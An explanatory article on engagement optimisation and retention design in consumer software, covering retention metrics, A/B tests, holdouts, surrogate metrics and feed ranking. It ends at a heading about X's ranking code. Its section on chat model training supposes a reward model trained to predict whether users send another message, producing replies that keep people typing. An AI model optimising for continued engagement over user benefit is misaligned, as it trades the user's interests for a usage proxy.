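# Engagement optimisation and retention design in consumer software, and whether they can be told apart from user benefit

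## Engagement, retention and user benefit: the terms and the question

Consumer software covers the apps and services that people use for themselves rather than for an employer, such as social networks, streaming services, games, language courses and chat assistants. The companies that run them record much of what users do, and most try to increase how much people use the product and how many come back. Engagement optimisation means changing a product to raise measured use, and retention design is the part of that work meant to bring users back. The dispute is over what a rise in use or return visits means. People will probably use a product more if it helps them more, but they will also do so if they find it hard to stop using.

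### The basic terms, with Duolingo as the example

Duolingo is a language-learning app with free and paid versions. Its *engagement* is its measured use, which a company can count in minutes, lessons, clicks or days. Duolingo's *Form 8-K/A* (2026), a filing containing a letter to shareholders, defines a daily active user as a unique user who engages with the app, or with the learning part of the website, on a given calendar day. A monthly active user does so in a given month. In the last quarter of 2025 Duolingo averaged 52.7 million daily and 133.1 million monthly users, so on a typical day about two in five of the month's users used it. Someone who did one short lesson counts the same as someone who studied for an hour.

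*Retention* is the share of a group of users who are still active, or active again, after a stated time. If 1,000 people install the app on 1 March and 300 of them use it on 31 March, 30-day retention is 30%. *Churn* is the share who stop in a stated period. If 400 of 10,000 subscribers cancel in a month, monthly churn is 4%. Free users who leave have no cancellation date, so an analyst has to decide how many days of inactivity count as leaving. *Personalisation* means adapting the product to one user using data about that user, as when a language app chooses tomorrow's exercises based on today's mistakes.

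The user metrics in Duolingo's results are daily users, monthly users and paid subscribers. None of them measures how much anybody learned.

### Why companies want use to rise

When software is funded by advertising, income depends almost directly on use, because each extra minute in a feed makes room for more ads. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reported that 3.58 billion people a day used its apps in December 2025. Over that year it showed 12% more ads at an average price 9% higher, which together imply about 22% more advertising income, and its total revenue was $200.97 billion. More time per user is an important source of growth, though Meta can also add users, fit more ads into each minute or charge more for each ad. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, say social media's business model relies on keeping users online for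 as long as possible. In a Los Angeles trial in 2026 over whether Meta and YouTube had addicted a young user, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied that such benchmarks reflected an effort to maximise scrolling.

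A subscriber pays the same fee for two hours of use a month as for sixty, so a subscription company cares mainly about renewal. If a constant share *c* of subscribers leaves each month, the average subscriber stays 1/*c* months. Cutting monthly churn from 4% to 3% lengthens the average stay from 25 months to about 33, with no change in price. Use matters mostly as a warning sign, because people who have stopped watching are likely to cancel. In its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Netflix described its aim as satisfying members so that they stay longer, recommend the service and value it more highly, and called engagement "one proxy" for the health of the business.

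Six months later, Netflix went further in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), writing that it had used "engagement" as shorthand for the value it delivers but that "not all hours are equal". It gave the example of live programming, which it expected to supply only about 1% of viewing hours in 2026, though live events accounted for six of its ten best days for new sign-ups in the past five years. Netflix had a motive to play down viewing hours, which had grown just 2% in the first half of the year, and in the same letter it announced that it would publish its viewing report once a year instead of twice. Still, its second-quarter revenue grew 13%, so subscription income can rise without much more viewing. Subscriptions can also have a perverse result, because a member who forgets to cancel pays in full and costs almost nothing to serve.

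In-app purchases are items that users buy inside a product, such as extra lives in a game or a costume for an avatar. Time spent in the product brings in no money unless someone buys something, so the company needs people to come back often enough to see offers and to care enough about something in the product to pay for it. In many games a small minority of players provides most of the income, so keeping those players is worth far more to the company than keeping the rest.

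Many companies mix the three, and the incentives can then conflict. Duolingo took 86% of its 2025 bookings (roughly, its sales) from subscriptions and the rest from ads, an English test and virtual goods. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told shareholders that the company had raised bookings per user mainly by adding "small amounts of friction", such as more ads and subscription prompts, and that he believed this was partly why growth in daily users had slowed. For 2026 the company chose to give up more than $50 million of bookings to reduce the friction. In the second quarter, daily users were up 23% on the year before and bookings only 8%, according to Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo*. That fits von Ahn's account, but the company also ran a one-time campaign around streaks (counts of consecutive days of use) and made other product changes, so the figures cannot show how much the friction mattered.

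Chat assistants are now moving into the same mixture. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers and pledged not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). By the end of August, it put its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*). Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, rejected ads. It argued in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase time spent and return visits, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. Both companies were describing their own intentions, and Anthropic was also setting itself apart from a competitor. Refusing ads does not remove the incentive to retain people either, since Anthropic gets part of its revenue from subscriptions.

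### Three meanings of user benefit

People who argue about engagement often switch between three meanings of user benefit. The first is satisfaction in the moment, or how much the person enjoys or approves of the product during use or just after, which companies estimate from ratings. The second is considered preference, or what the person wants on reflection. The third is measured outcomes, which are changes an outside observer can check, such as changes in test scores, sleep or savings.

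Suppose a learner opens a language app at eleven at night and plays easy matching games for fifty minutes. She enjoys them and would give the session five stars. The next morning she is tired and wishes she had stopped after ten minutes. A month later she does better on a vocabulary test than she would have done without the late sessions. The session was a benefit if judged by her satisfaction or her test score, but a mistake if judged by her considered preference. It was also a mistake if the measured outcome is her sleep rather than her vocabulary. The company's records show fifty minutes of use and one more active day whichever measure is used.

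Each idea has a weakness. Ratings don't capture what happens later. Considered preference respects the user's aims, but researchers mostly learn about it by asking, and people may describe who they would like to be. Outcomes look the most objective, but someone has to choose which outcome counts, and the user might have chosen another. Researchers who study recommender systems (software that selects what to show each user) have usually avoided the choice by taking the platform's perspective. In that field, "regret" normally means what the platform lost by making a worse recommendation than it could have. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a paper on recommending activities and trips, instead examines what the user lost by following the recommendation, and notes that only a few studies do this.

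### The case for trusting what people do

Revealed preference is the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Zuckerberg gave a plain version of it in court when he said that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*).

The argument also depends on what users give up and what they know. An hour in one app is an hour they could have spent on something else, including a rival product a tap away, whereas they give up almost nothing by answering a questionnaire. Someone who comes back after a month also knows what the product is like, and knows things about their own evenings, moods and obligations that no product manager can see. That knowledge, and the many chances they have had to stay away, make retention better evidence than time spent.

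If a company decides that people watch too many game shows and ought to see more documentaries, it substitutes its staff's judgement for that of millions of adults about their own leisure. Those staff may have narrower tastes than their users, and they suffer none of the consequences if they are wrong. Defenders of the industry add that a company that harms its users will eventually lose them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that decisions that are profitable but bad for people's well-being are not good for the company in the long run. Mosseri had a stake in the matter, but the mechanism is plausible wherever users can notice the harm and leave.

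There is some experimental support as well. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, was substantially higher with personalised rankings than when everyone saw the same bestsellers. Some people gained more than others. But economists normally estimate consumer surplus from people's choices, so this result shows that personalisation helps people get what they choose, not whether they are right to choose it.

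### The doubt

People also return out of habit, obligation or weak self-control. A commuter opens an app without consciously deciding to. A parent stays in a messaging group because the school posts its notices there, and a learner does a lesson at midnight to save a 300-day streak. Some interfaces also pressure or obstruct users, through designs that critics call dark patterns.

Lanier raised this difficulty by asking Zuckerberg whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied, adding that he did not think it applied. The logic behind the question is sound. An observation supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose that use rises in 80% of cases when a product becomes more valuable, and also in 80% of cases when it becomes harder to resist. A rise in use would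 then not help an observer tell which had happened, so they would need evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that one guest has nearly emptied. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying. The same behaviour therefore supports different conclusions depending on the food, and online platforms offer both content like chips and content like salad.

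The three build a formal model of users whose impulses conflict with their longer-term wishes. In the model, a platform that wants only to make its users happy, but judges their happiness from their behaviour, can still make them worse off. They grant that longer sessions would mean more benefit for a user without such impulses. Their argument rests on counting the longer-term wishes as the person's actual preferences. A defender of revealed preference can contest this, because the guest who enjoyed the chips might not agree that the longer-term wish should override that enjoyment.

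*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix viewing data, states that increased retention should reflect greater consumer welfare but avoids precise claims about welfare, because the mechanisms behind people's choices can have different welfare interpretations. Courts and regulators have been less hesitant. Negreiro and Anaç report that the European Commission made a preliminary finding in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design breached the EU's Digital Services Act, and that a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design in March. Liability does not require anyone to work out what share of people's use was unwanted, so the problem of measuring that share remains.

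### How a chat model is trained

In a chat assistant the replies are the product, and training shapes them. Developers first train a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of text. The model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so people or other models write good replies to sample requests, and the developers adjust the numbers to make such replies more probable. Good replies are slow to write, and it is easier to say which of two replies is better than to compose the best one. Graders therefore compare pairs of replies to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The developers use these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. In the usual formula, the probability that a grader prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where *a* and *b* are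 the two scores. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two.

The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the chat model replies to many requests, the reward model scores the replies, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score when the chat model drifts far from its starting version, because otherwise training can settle on strange text that scores well but helps nobody. The comparisons used to train the reward model can come from paid graders, from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or from another model that applies written rules. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model. The algorithm works the same way whatever the score measures. If developers trained the reward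 model to predict whether a user will send another message, they would get a chat model whose replies keep people typing. Graders' scores have a milder version of the same problem, since each one rests on somebody's choice between two texts, usually made before anyone could know whether the advice was good.

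## How product teams measure retention and test changes

Product teams want to know whether people will still be using the product in six months, but they usually have to decide within weeks, so they rely on early metrics. Graders who score chat replies have the same timing problem.

### One thousand new users

Day-N retention is the share of new users who use an app N days after installing it. Suppose 1,000 people install an app on 1 March. If 400 of them open it on 2 March and 200 on 8 March, day-1 retention is 40% and day-7 retention is 20%. The 200 people on day 7 need not be among the 400 from day 1. Some teams instead count everyone who returns on day 7 or later, which gives a higher figure from the same records. Two companies' numbers are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

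A second common measure divides daily active users by monthly active users. If 640 of the 1,000 use the app at least once in the thirty days after installing it, and their active days add up to 4,800, then the average day has 160 users. The ratio is 160/640, or 25%, which means the average monthly user was active on 7.5 days out of 30. The ratio can rise even when fewer people use the app. If 140 people who each opened the app once had never opened it, the remaining 500 would have 4,660 active days between them, and the ratio would be 31%.

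Now suppose that 384 of the 640 use the app at some point in the following thirty days. The other 256 have churned, so monthly churn is 40%.

People in the industry also use "retention" more loosely. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It counts daily users, monthly users and sessions as retention, because each records an active choice to open the product. It uses "engagement" only for what people do to an item once they are inside, such as clicking or watching.

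### Why small changes in daily return matter

Suppose everyone who is active on a given day returns the next day with the same probability *r*, and a run of active days ends at the first missed day. Every run lasts at least one day. It lasts at least two days with probability *r*, at least three with probability *r*², and so on, so its expected length is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). Raising *r* from 0.80 to 0.82 lengthens the expected run by 11%, from 5 days to about 5.6. The same two-point increase from 0.90 lengthens it by 25%, from 10 days to 12.5.

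Average retention is harder to interpret because users differ. If a product starts with 500 keen users who return each day with probability 0.9 and 500 casual users who return with probability 0.5, 70% come back on the first day. The 700 who remain are mostly keen, and about 76% of them come back on the second day, though nobody's habits have changed. A product that stops attracting newcomers can show rising retention for this reason alone.

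### Duolingo's growth model

Growth in Duolingo's daily users had slowed to a single-digit annual rate by mid-2018, according to Jorge Mazal, then its head of product, in *How Duolingo reignited user growth* (Lenny's Newsletter). The team responsible for daily users was struggling to find changes that increased that number, so the company's data scientists broke it into parts. Their model puts everyone who has ever used the app into one of seven states each day.

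| State | Active today? | Most recent earlier use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New | Yes | None |
| Current | Yes | Within the past week |
| Reactivated | Yes | Within the past month, but not the past week |
| Resurrected | Yes | More than 30 days ago |
| At-risk weekly | No | Within the past week |
| At-risk monthly | No | Within the past month, but not the past week |
| Dormant | No | At least 30 days ago |

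Daily users are the sum of the four active states. Adding the at-risk weekly group gives weekly users, and adding the at-risk monthly group to that gives monthly users. The model also tracks the share of people in each state who move to another from one day to the next. Current-user retention, for example, is the share of today's current users who come back tomorrow. The model is a Markov model, so a person's chance of moving depends only on the state they are in now, not on how they got there.

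In a simplified version with invented numbers, the app had 10,000 current users yesterday, and 80% of them, or 8,000, return today. It also had 1,000 new users, of whom 40%, or 400, return, and 8,000 at-risk weekly users, of whom 20%, or 1,600, return. These two groups add 2,000 people, so today's total is again 10,000. If that inflow stays at 2,000 a day, the number of current users settles at 2,000/(1 − *r*), where *r* is current-user retention. Raising *r* from 0.80 to 0.82 increases the total to about 11,100. Raising new-user retention by the same two points adds only 20 people a day to the inflow, and the total settles at 10,100.

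Duolingo ran this kind of comparison on its own data. It simulated raising each rate by 2% a month and found that current-user retention had the largest effect on daily users. The comparison favours rates that are already high, since 2% of an 80% rate is 1.6 points and 2% of a 1% rate is 0.02 points. It also doesn't show whether a rate can be raised in practice. The company therefore set up a team to test whether it could raise current-user retention and whether doing so raised daily use. Duolingo reports that retention rose, that this increased daily use, and that the framework helped to quadruple daily users between 2019 and 2023.

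By then 90% of daily users were in the "current" state, and the company worried that the average had become too coarse to guide decisions. A more important limit for judging user benefit is that the states don't distinguish a learner who stops after reaching her goal from one who gives up in frustration. Both become dormant, and the model counts both as losses.

### An A/B test, step by step

Suppose the team wants to know whether a redesigned lesson screen raises day-7 retention. A program randomly assigns each new user to the old screen (the control) or the new one (the treatment), and the user sees the same version on every visit. The groups then differ only by chance and by the screen. Holidays, press coverage and rival products affect both groups alike. The team also checks the group sizes, because if it planned an even split and the groups are clearly uneven, there is probably a bug.

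After enough time has passed, the team compares the metric between the two groups. If each group has 100,000 users, and day-7 retention is 20.0% in the control and 20.6% in the treatment, the difference is 0.6 percentage points, a lift of 3%. Some of that difference may be due to chance, so the analyst computes a 95% confidence interval, using a method that would capture the true difference in 95% of repeated tests. Here the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.95 points. It excludes zero, so the team calls the result statistically significant. With 10,000 users in each group, the same difference would have an interval from about −0.5 to 1.7 points, and the team could not rule out that the new screen lowers retention.

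In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Kohavi, Deng and other Microsoft researchers recommend continually running "A/A tests", in which both groups get the same product. About one in twenty of these tests should show a significant difference by chance. If many more do, something in the system is broken. Likewise, a team that looks at forty metrics in a real test should expect about two to look significant even if the change does nothing.

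For that reason, and because metrics often conflict, teams choose in advance an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure that decides whether a test has succeeded and that may combine several weighted metrics. They also set guardrail metrics, such as crashes, loading time or visits per user, and can block a launch if these worsen, even if the main criterion improves. Kohavi, Tang and Xu describe a test of a new layout for ad titles on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. An alarm went off within hours because revenue was suspiciously high, but the 12% increase was real and worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The user-experience metrics did not fall significantly. They add that revenue alone would be a poor criterion because a team could raise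 it by filling the site with ads.

A guardrail metric that did not fall significantly may still have fallen. If the interval for the effect on visits per user runs from −1% to +0.8%, the change passes the guardrail, though it may be reducing visits by 1%. Guardrails protect users only from harms that the team measures, in a test large enough to detect them.

If the criterion improves and the guardrails hold, the team widens the release in stages. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) explains that Bing started with a small experiment and then expanded it to about 10% of users. Bing found that changes often unintentionally moved revenue up or down by 1%. Staff are also bad at guessing what will work. According to Kohavi and colleagues, only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to improve.

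Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, they estimate that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users now run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Typical tests last between three days and three months. They note that chat assistants raise similar problems, though the change being tested is to the model or its standing instructions rather than to a ranking algorithm. For example, OpenAI ran an A/B test on an update to its GPT-4o model, and Meta has engagement measures for its chat characters.

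### When the metric moved the wrong way

A bug in one Bing experiment gave people very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, both measures that Bing's executives used to judge progress. People searched again because their first attempt had failed, and clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the results.

To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

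queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number cannot be used to compare the versions. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a fall can mean that people found the answer sooner or gave up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

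This still relies on the revealed-preference assumption, but applies it to visits instead of queries. The assumption has some support for search engines. In a later experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing made its results worse on purpose. People at first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Search engine users can tell when an answer is bad, and they can switch to a rival in seconds. The assumption is weaker where people cannot easily judge what they are getting, or where they stay because their friends use the product.

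Google's problem was that people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, so a change that earns more this week may earn less later. Suppose showing more ads immediately raises clicks by 15%, but people's willingness to click then falls by 18%. Clicks end up at 1.15 × 0.82, or about 0.94, of their original level, a loss of about 6%.

Running the test for longer is not enough to measure what users learn from the extra ads, because the ads' direct effect also changes with the seasons and with other changes to the system, and those shifts can be larger than the effect of learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two solutions in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The first is to show both groups identical ads again after the test ends. Any difference that remains must come from what people learned during the test. The second works while the test is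 still running. Each day, Google showed the new version to a fresh random set of users who had otherwise seen only the old one, and compared them with the group that had been seeing the new version for weeks. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so a difference in clicks reflected their different histories.

The studies usually lasted about three months. In ten of them, which varied how many ads people saw and how Google ranked them, people's willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the three report positive effects on both user experience and the business. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the related conference paper, attributes the changes in willingness to click to how relevant earlier ads had been and how good the pages they linked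 to were. The evidence comes from the company that benefits from the conclusion, but Google gave up short-term revenue because of it, which suggests that its managers believed the result.

In an experiment that ran for more than a year, Facebook sent people in the treatment group only the relevant notifications. Sigerson and colleagues report that time spent fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year. A team that judged the change by time spent in a two-week test would have rejected it. Time spent may have risen because people who get fewer useless alerts pay more attention to the rest and are less likely to switch them all off.

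Instagram has since made a similar change. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that sends fewer, more varied notifications and gets higher engagement rates. A higher rate is weaker evidence than Facebook's result. If 100 notifications lead to 10 visits, and the team drops 50 that produced only 2 of them, the rate rises from 10% to 16% while visits fall to 8.

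These cases are probably famous because they are unusual. Most of the specialists in the 2026 workshop did not think effects commonly change sign between the short and long run. Microsoft's researchers once looked for an experiment whose significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction and could not find one. Changes in size are much more common. When Pinterest, a site for saving and sharing images, put a badge on its app, daily users rose by 7% soon after, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. At Pandora, an internet radio service, the effects of running more ads could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year.

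The workshop's participants named areas where reversals are more likely: changes to how a platform weighs content quality, games that push purchases too hard, and some pricing tests. In the first two, at least, the company can gain quickly by giving people something worse. The evidence that short tests are usually right comes mostly from ordinary changes, so it is less reassuring about the changes users would most want checked. The cases also partly support the industry's argument that harming users eventually costs the company money. In each case, though, the company noticed the loss only because someone ran an unusually long or careful test, and that test still measured only use or revenue.

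### Long-term holdouts

A long-term holdout is a random group of users who do not get new features for months or years while everyone else does. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes Facebook's holdout as a clean control group that lets the company measure the combined effect of many experiments over a longer period. Adding up the lifts from individual tests would usually overstate that effect, because teams launch the versions that did well, and some of those did well by luck. The lifts may also overlap, since two features can take up the same spare time.

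Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the metrics that decide a single launch, usually after a week or two, from the holdout comparisons that companies use to set team goals over six to twelve months. The two can give opposite results. Facebook kept one random group whose feed ranking had fewer of the terms that push down low-quality posts, including clickbait. After a month these people were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, so a launch test would have favoured removing the terms. After two years they were less active than everyone else.

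*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a holdout that Pinterest built around content instead of features. The company wanted to know whether showing people new, unproven posts was worth the immediate loss of engagement. Users in the holdout group see only posts that existed before the experiment began. Everyone else also sees new posts, but Pinterest randomly removes an equal amount of material from their pool so that both groups' pools are the same size. Later gains in retention outweighed the early loss of engagement.

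Because that answer takes a long time to get, Pinterest's engineers use two quicker measures. One counts how many new posts "graduate" by collecting a set number of positive reactions within a set number of days. The other, which works in an ordinary A/B test, counts positive reactions to posts that have not yet had a fair trial. The engineers then use the holdout to check the quick measures.

Holdouts require engineers to keep old versions running, and if the new features are good, the people in the holdout go without them. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) analyses a further difficulty with social features. Two people can't use a new way of interacting if either of them is in the holdout. If the holdout contains a random tenth of users, someone in the treatment group can use the feature with only about nine in ten of their contacts, so a simple comparison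 understates its effect.

### Surrogate metrics

Most teams cannot wait for holdout results, so they predict the long-run effect from early data. A surrogate is a short-term metric that stands in for a slow one. The simplest surrogate is the early effect on the same long-term metric, such as the effect on daily users after one week instead of six months. The workshop's participants agreed that this surrogate is often hard to outperform.

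The more elaborate version is the surrogate index. Using data on past users whose long-run outcomes are known, an analyst fits a formula that predicts those outcomes from the users' first weeks of behaviour. The analyst then applies the formula to every user in the new experiment, and the difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-run effect.

This depends on two assumptions. Surrogacy requires that people with the same early behaviour have the same long-run prospects whether or not they got the new version. Comparability requires that the link between early and late behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Suppose an app offers a prize for using it seven days in a row. Use in the first week goes up, and past data link heavy first-week use to staying for months, so the index predicts a large gain. But the new heavy users were interested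 in the prize rather than the product, unlike the heavy users in the past data. A workshop participant gave a similar example of "metric gaming", in which a team learns that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60 and starts sending a notification every seven days.

Researchers at Netflix checked the method against 200 finished A/B tests containing 1,098 test groups. *PROXIMA* (2026), a paper on rating the reliability of such metrics, reports that predictions from the first 14 days agreed with the results at 63 days 95% of the time. Their precision for launch decisions was 79%, meaning that the later data would also support 79% of the recommended launches. Agreement can be higher than precision because most tests find nothing worth launching. If 100 of 1,000 cases are recommended for launch based on the early data, and 21 of those are mistakes, the method can miss another 29 good launches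 and still agree with the later data in 950 cases. For judging the changes that reach users, the error rate of about one in five is more relevant than the 95% agreement.

Researchers have recently tried to weaken the assumptions. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) use records from 196 experiments at DoorDash, a food-delivery company, and treat each finished experiment, rather than each user, as an example to learn from. For a new test that has run for 20 days, their method finds past tests with similar early effects and uses the way those effects developed to predict the effect on day 55. The method doesn't assume that early behaviour predicts later behaviour in the same way for treated and untreated users. However, it requires many long experiments, which Sigerson and colleagues say few platforms have, and it may fail on a change unlike anything the company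 has tried.

Another approach corrects the predictions using people whose outcome is already known. Suppose a streaming service wants to measure 90-day retention among users who sign up over twelve weeks. Four months after the start, about a third of them have reached day 90. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, compares the surrogate index with methods that use this third to estimate and correct the prediction error. The index was more precise when its assumptions held but very inaccurate when they did not. On data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, its estimate was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check meant to detect the problem flagged it in only 11% of trials. Chen recommends the corrected estimates as the main analysis if there are enough known outcomes and they come from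 a random subset of users. Early sign-ups may differ from later ones, so the second condition may not hold.

Averages can also hide departures. Simionato and Li (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, point out that a change that looks good in the short run and neutral in the long run can still lose value because it drove some users away in the meantime. They propose adding up the value users generate over time instead of looking only at the long-run effect.

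Better surrogates would help a company predict long-run retention or revenue. Whether they would also help it predict user benefit depends on which long-run outcome it chooses. The same methods could predict a learner's test score in six months, or whether she is glad she signed up, if the company recorded those outcomes for enough people.

### A sports assistant and a before-and-after comparison

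All of these methods start with random assignment. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, shows how much is lost without it. The paper describes a chat assistant that answers questions about players, games and statistics, which Alibaba launched in mainland China in June 2026 and upgraded over the summer. It compares thirty days of use of the old version in July with thirty days of use of the new version in October. Day-7 retention, which the paper defines as the share of users who return exactly seven days after their first observed active date, was 2.39 times as high in October. Questions per user were 1.36 times as high, and the share of people active on at least three days was 2.27 times as high.

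The sporting calendar changed along with the software. Many of the paper's examples come from American professional basketball, which is in its offseason in July and starts its regular season in October. A fan who asks about a game in October will probably have another game to ask about a week later. Questions about player transactions fell from 32.1% of all questions in the offseason to 3.7% in the regular season, while those about predictions, schedules and game analysis rose from a combined 8.0% to 20.4%. If 5% of July users and 12% of October users would return after a week regardless of version, retention would rise 2.4-fold without any effect from the upgrade.

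The users may also have differed. In July the product was about a month old, and many people were probably just trying it out. By October some of them had left, and new users may have arrived through advertising or recommendations. The definition of retention is also unclear. If "first observed" means first within the thirty-day window, the October figure includes people who had already used the assistant for months, who would be more likely to return than newcomers.

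The ratio also does not show the absolute size of the change. Chen and colleagues withhold the absolute values, citing privacy and commercial sensitivity. A ratio of 2.39 could mean a rise from 2% to 4.8% or from 20% to 47.8%. Readers cannot calculate a confidence interval without the rates and the number of users.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the periods covered different phases of the competition and that the upgrade alone cannot account for the difference. They have better evidence that the answers improved. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the factual correctness score assigned by another AI model rose from 75.8 to 86.3 out of 100, and the average wait fell from 26.4 to 15.5 seconds. Those comparisons do not depend on the season or on who was using the product, and accuracy is closer to user benefit than a return visit is.

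Alibaba could have measured the upgrade's effect on retention by keeping a random tenth of users on the old version during October. Both groups would have had the same games to ask about, so the difference in their retention would have shown the effect of the upgrade as a whole. The new version was more accurate and faster, and its answers were more than two and a half times as long, so the company would have had to test these changes one at a time to separate their effects.

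## How feeds and product features are built to hold attention

Large platforms use many of their experiments to adjust the order of posts in a feed and the features around it that keep people scrolling or bring them back.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a social app, the company could show any of hundreds of millions of recent posts. Software first picks a shortlist, mostly recent posts from accounts the user follows and strangers' posts that resemble things the user has liked. Twitter, now X, said in 2023 that its shortlist held about 1,500 posts. Filters then remove posts the user has already seen or that come from blocked accounts.

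A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like, share, comment on or hide each candidate. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company's staff choose the weights. Suppose the two candidates are a friend's photo of a new dog and a neighbour's complaint about parking permits, and a like has a weight of 1.

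| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts 2 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog photo | 30% | 2% | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Parking complaint | 10% | 8% | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The dog post ranks first with the lower weight, and the complaint ranks first with the higher one. The order flips when the weight on comments passes about 3.3, though neither the posts nor the user's tastes have changed. Platforms also use negative weights. If there is a 1% chance that the user will hide the complaint, and hiding has a weight of −20, its score falls by 0.20 and it drops back below the dog post.

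Every term in this formula is a prediction of behaviour. A comment that thanks the author counts the same as one that insults the author, unless someone trains the model to tell them apart. What the user wants on reflection affects the order of the feed only if the company adds a term for it, such as the predicted answer to a survey question.

### What YouTube and Facebook chose to count

YouTube originally favoured videos that people clicked on, which helped videos with misleading titles. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people kept watching. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at the company, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%, and that YouTube accepted the loss because it thought watch time was a better sign of value. YouTube also set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level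 at the time, and reached it that October.

Goodrow explained the reasoning in a chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), using two videos on how to tie a bow tie. One teaches the knot in a minute. The other is ten minutes long, full of jokes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie the knot. A colleague from Google's search engine would have put the short one first, while Goodrow preferred the long one. Watch time supports Goodrow's choice if people come to YouTube for entertainment, and the colleague's if they are in a hurry. YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. It counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". This measure accounts for satisfaction, but only as viewers judge it soon after watching.

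In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told Facebook users that the feed would put more weight on "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. Soon afterwards he told investors that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%.

The Wall Street Journal described the formula in 2021, using internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30. With a weight of 30, the parking complaint in the example above would outscore the dog post by 2.5 to 0.9. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more outraged to suit the new ranking. One Polish party told Facebook that the negative share of the party's posts had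 risen from half to 80%.

The Washington Post reported from the same documents that Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero in 2020. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. So for at least some of the time that the reaction carried weight, the company had been making the feed worse without increasing use.

### The ranking code that X published

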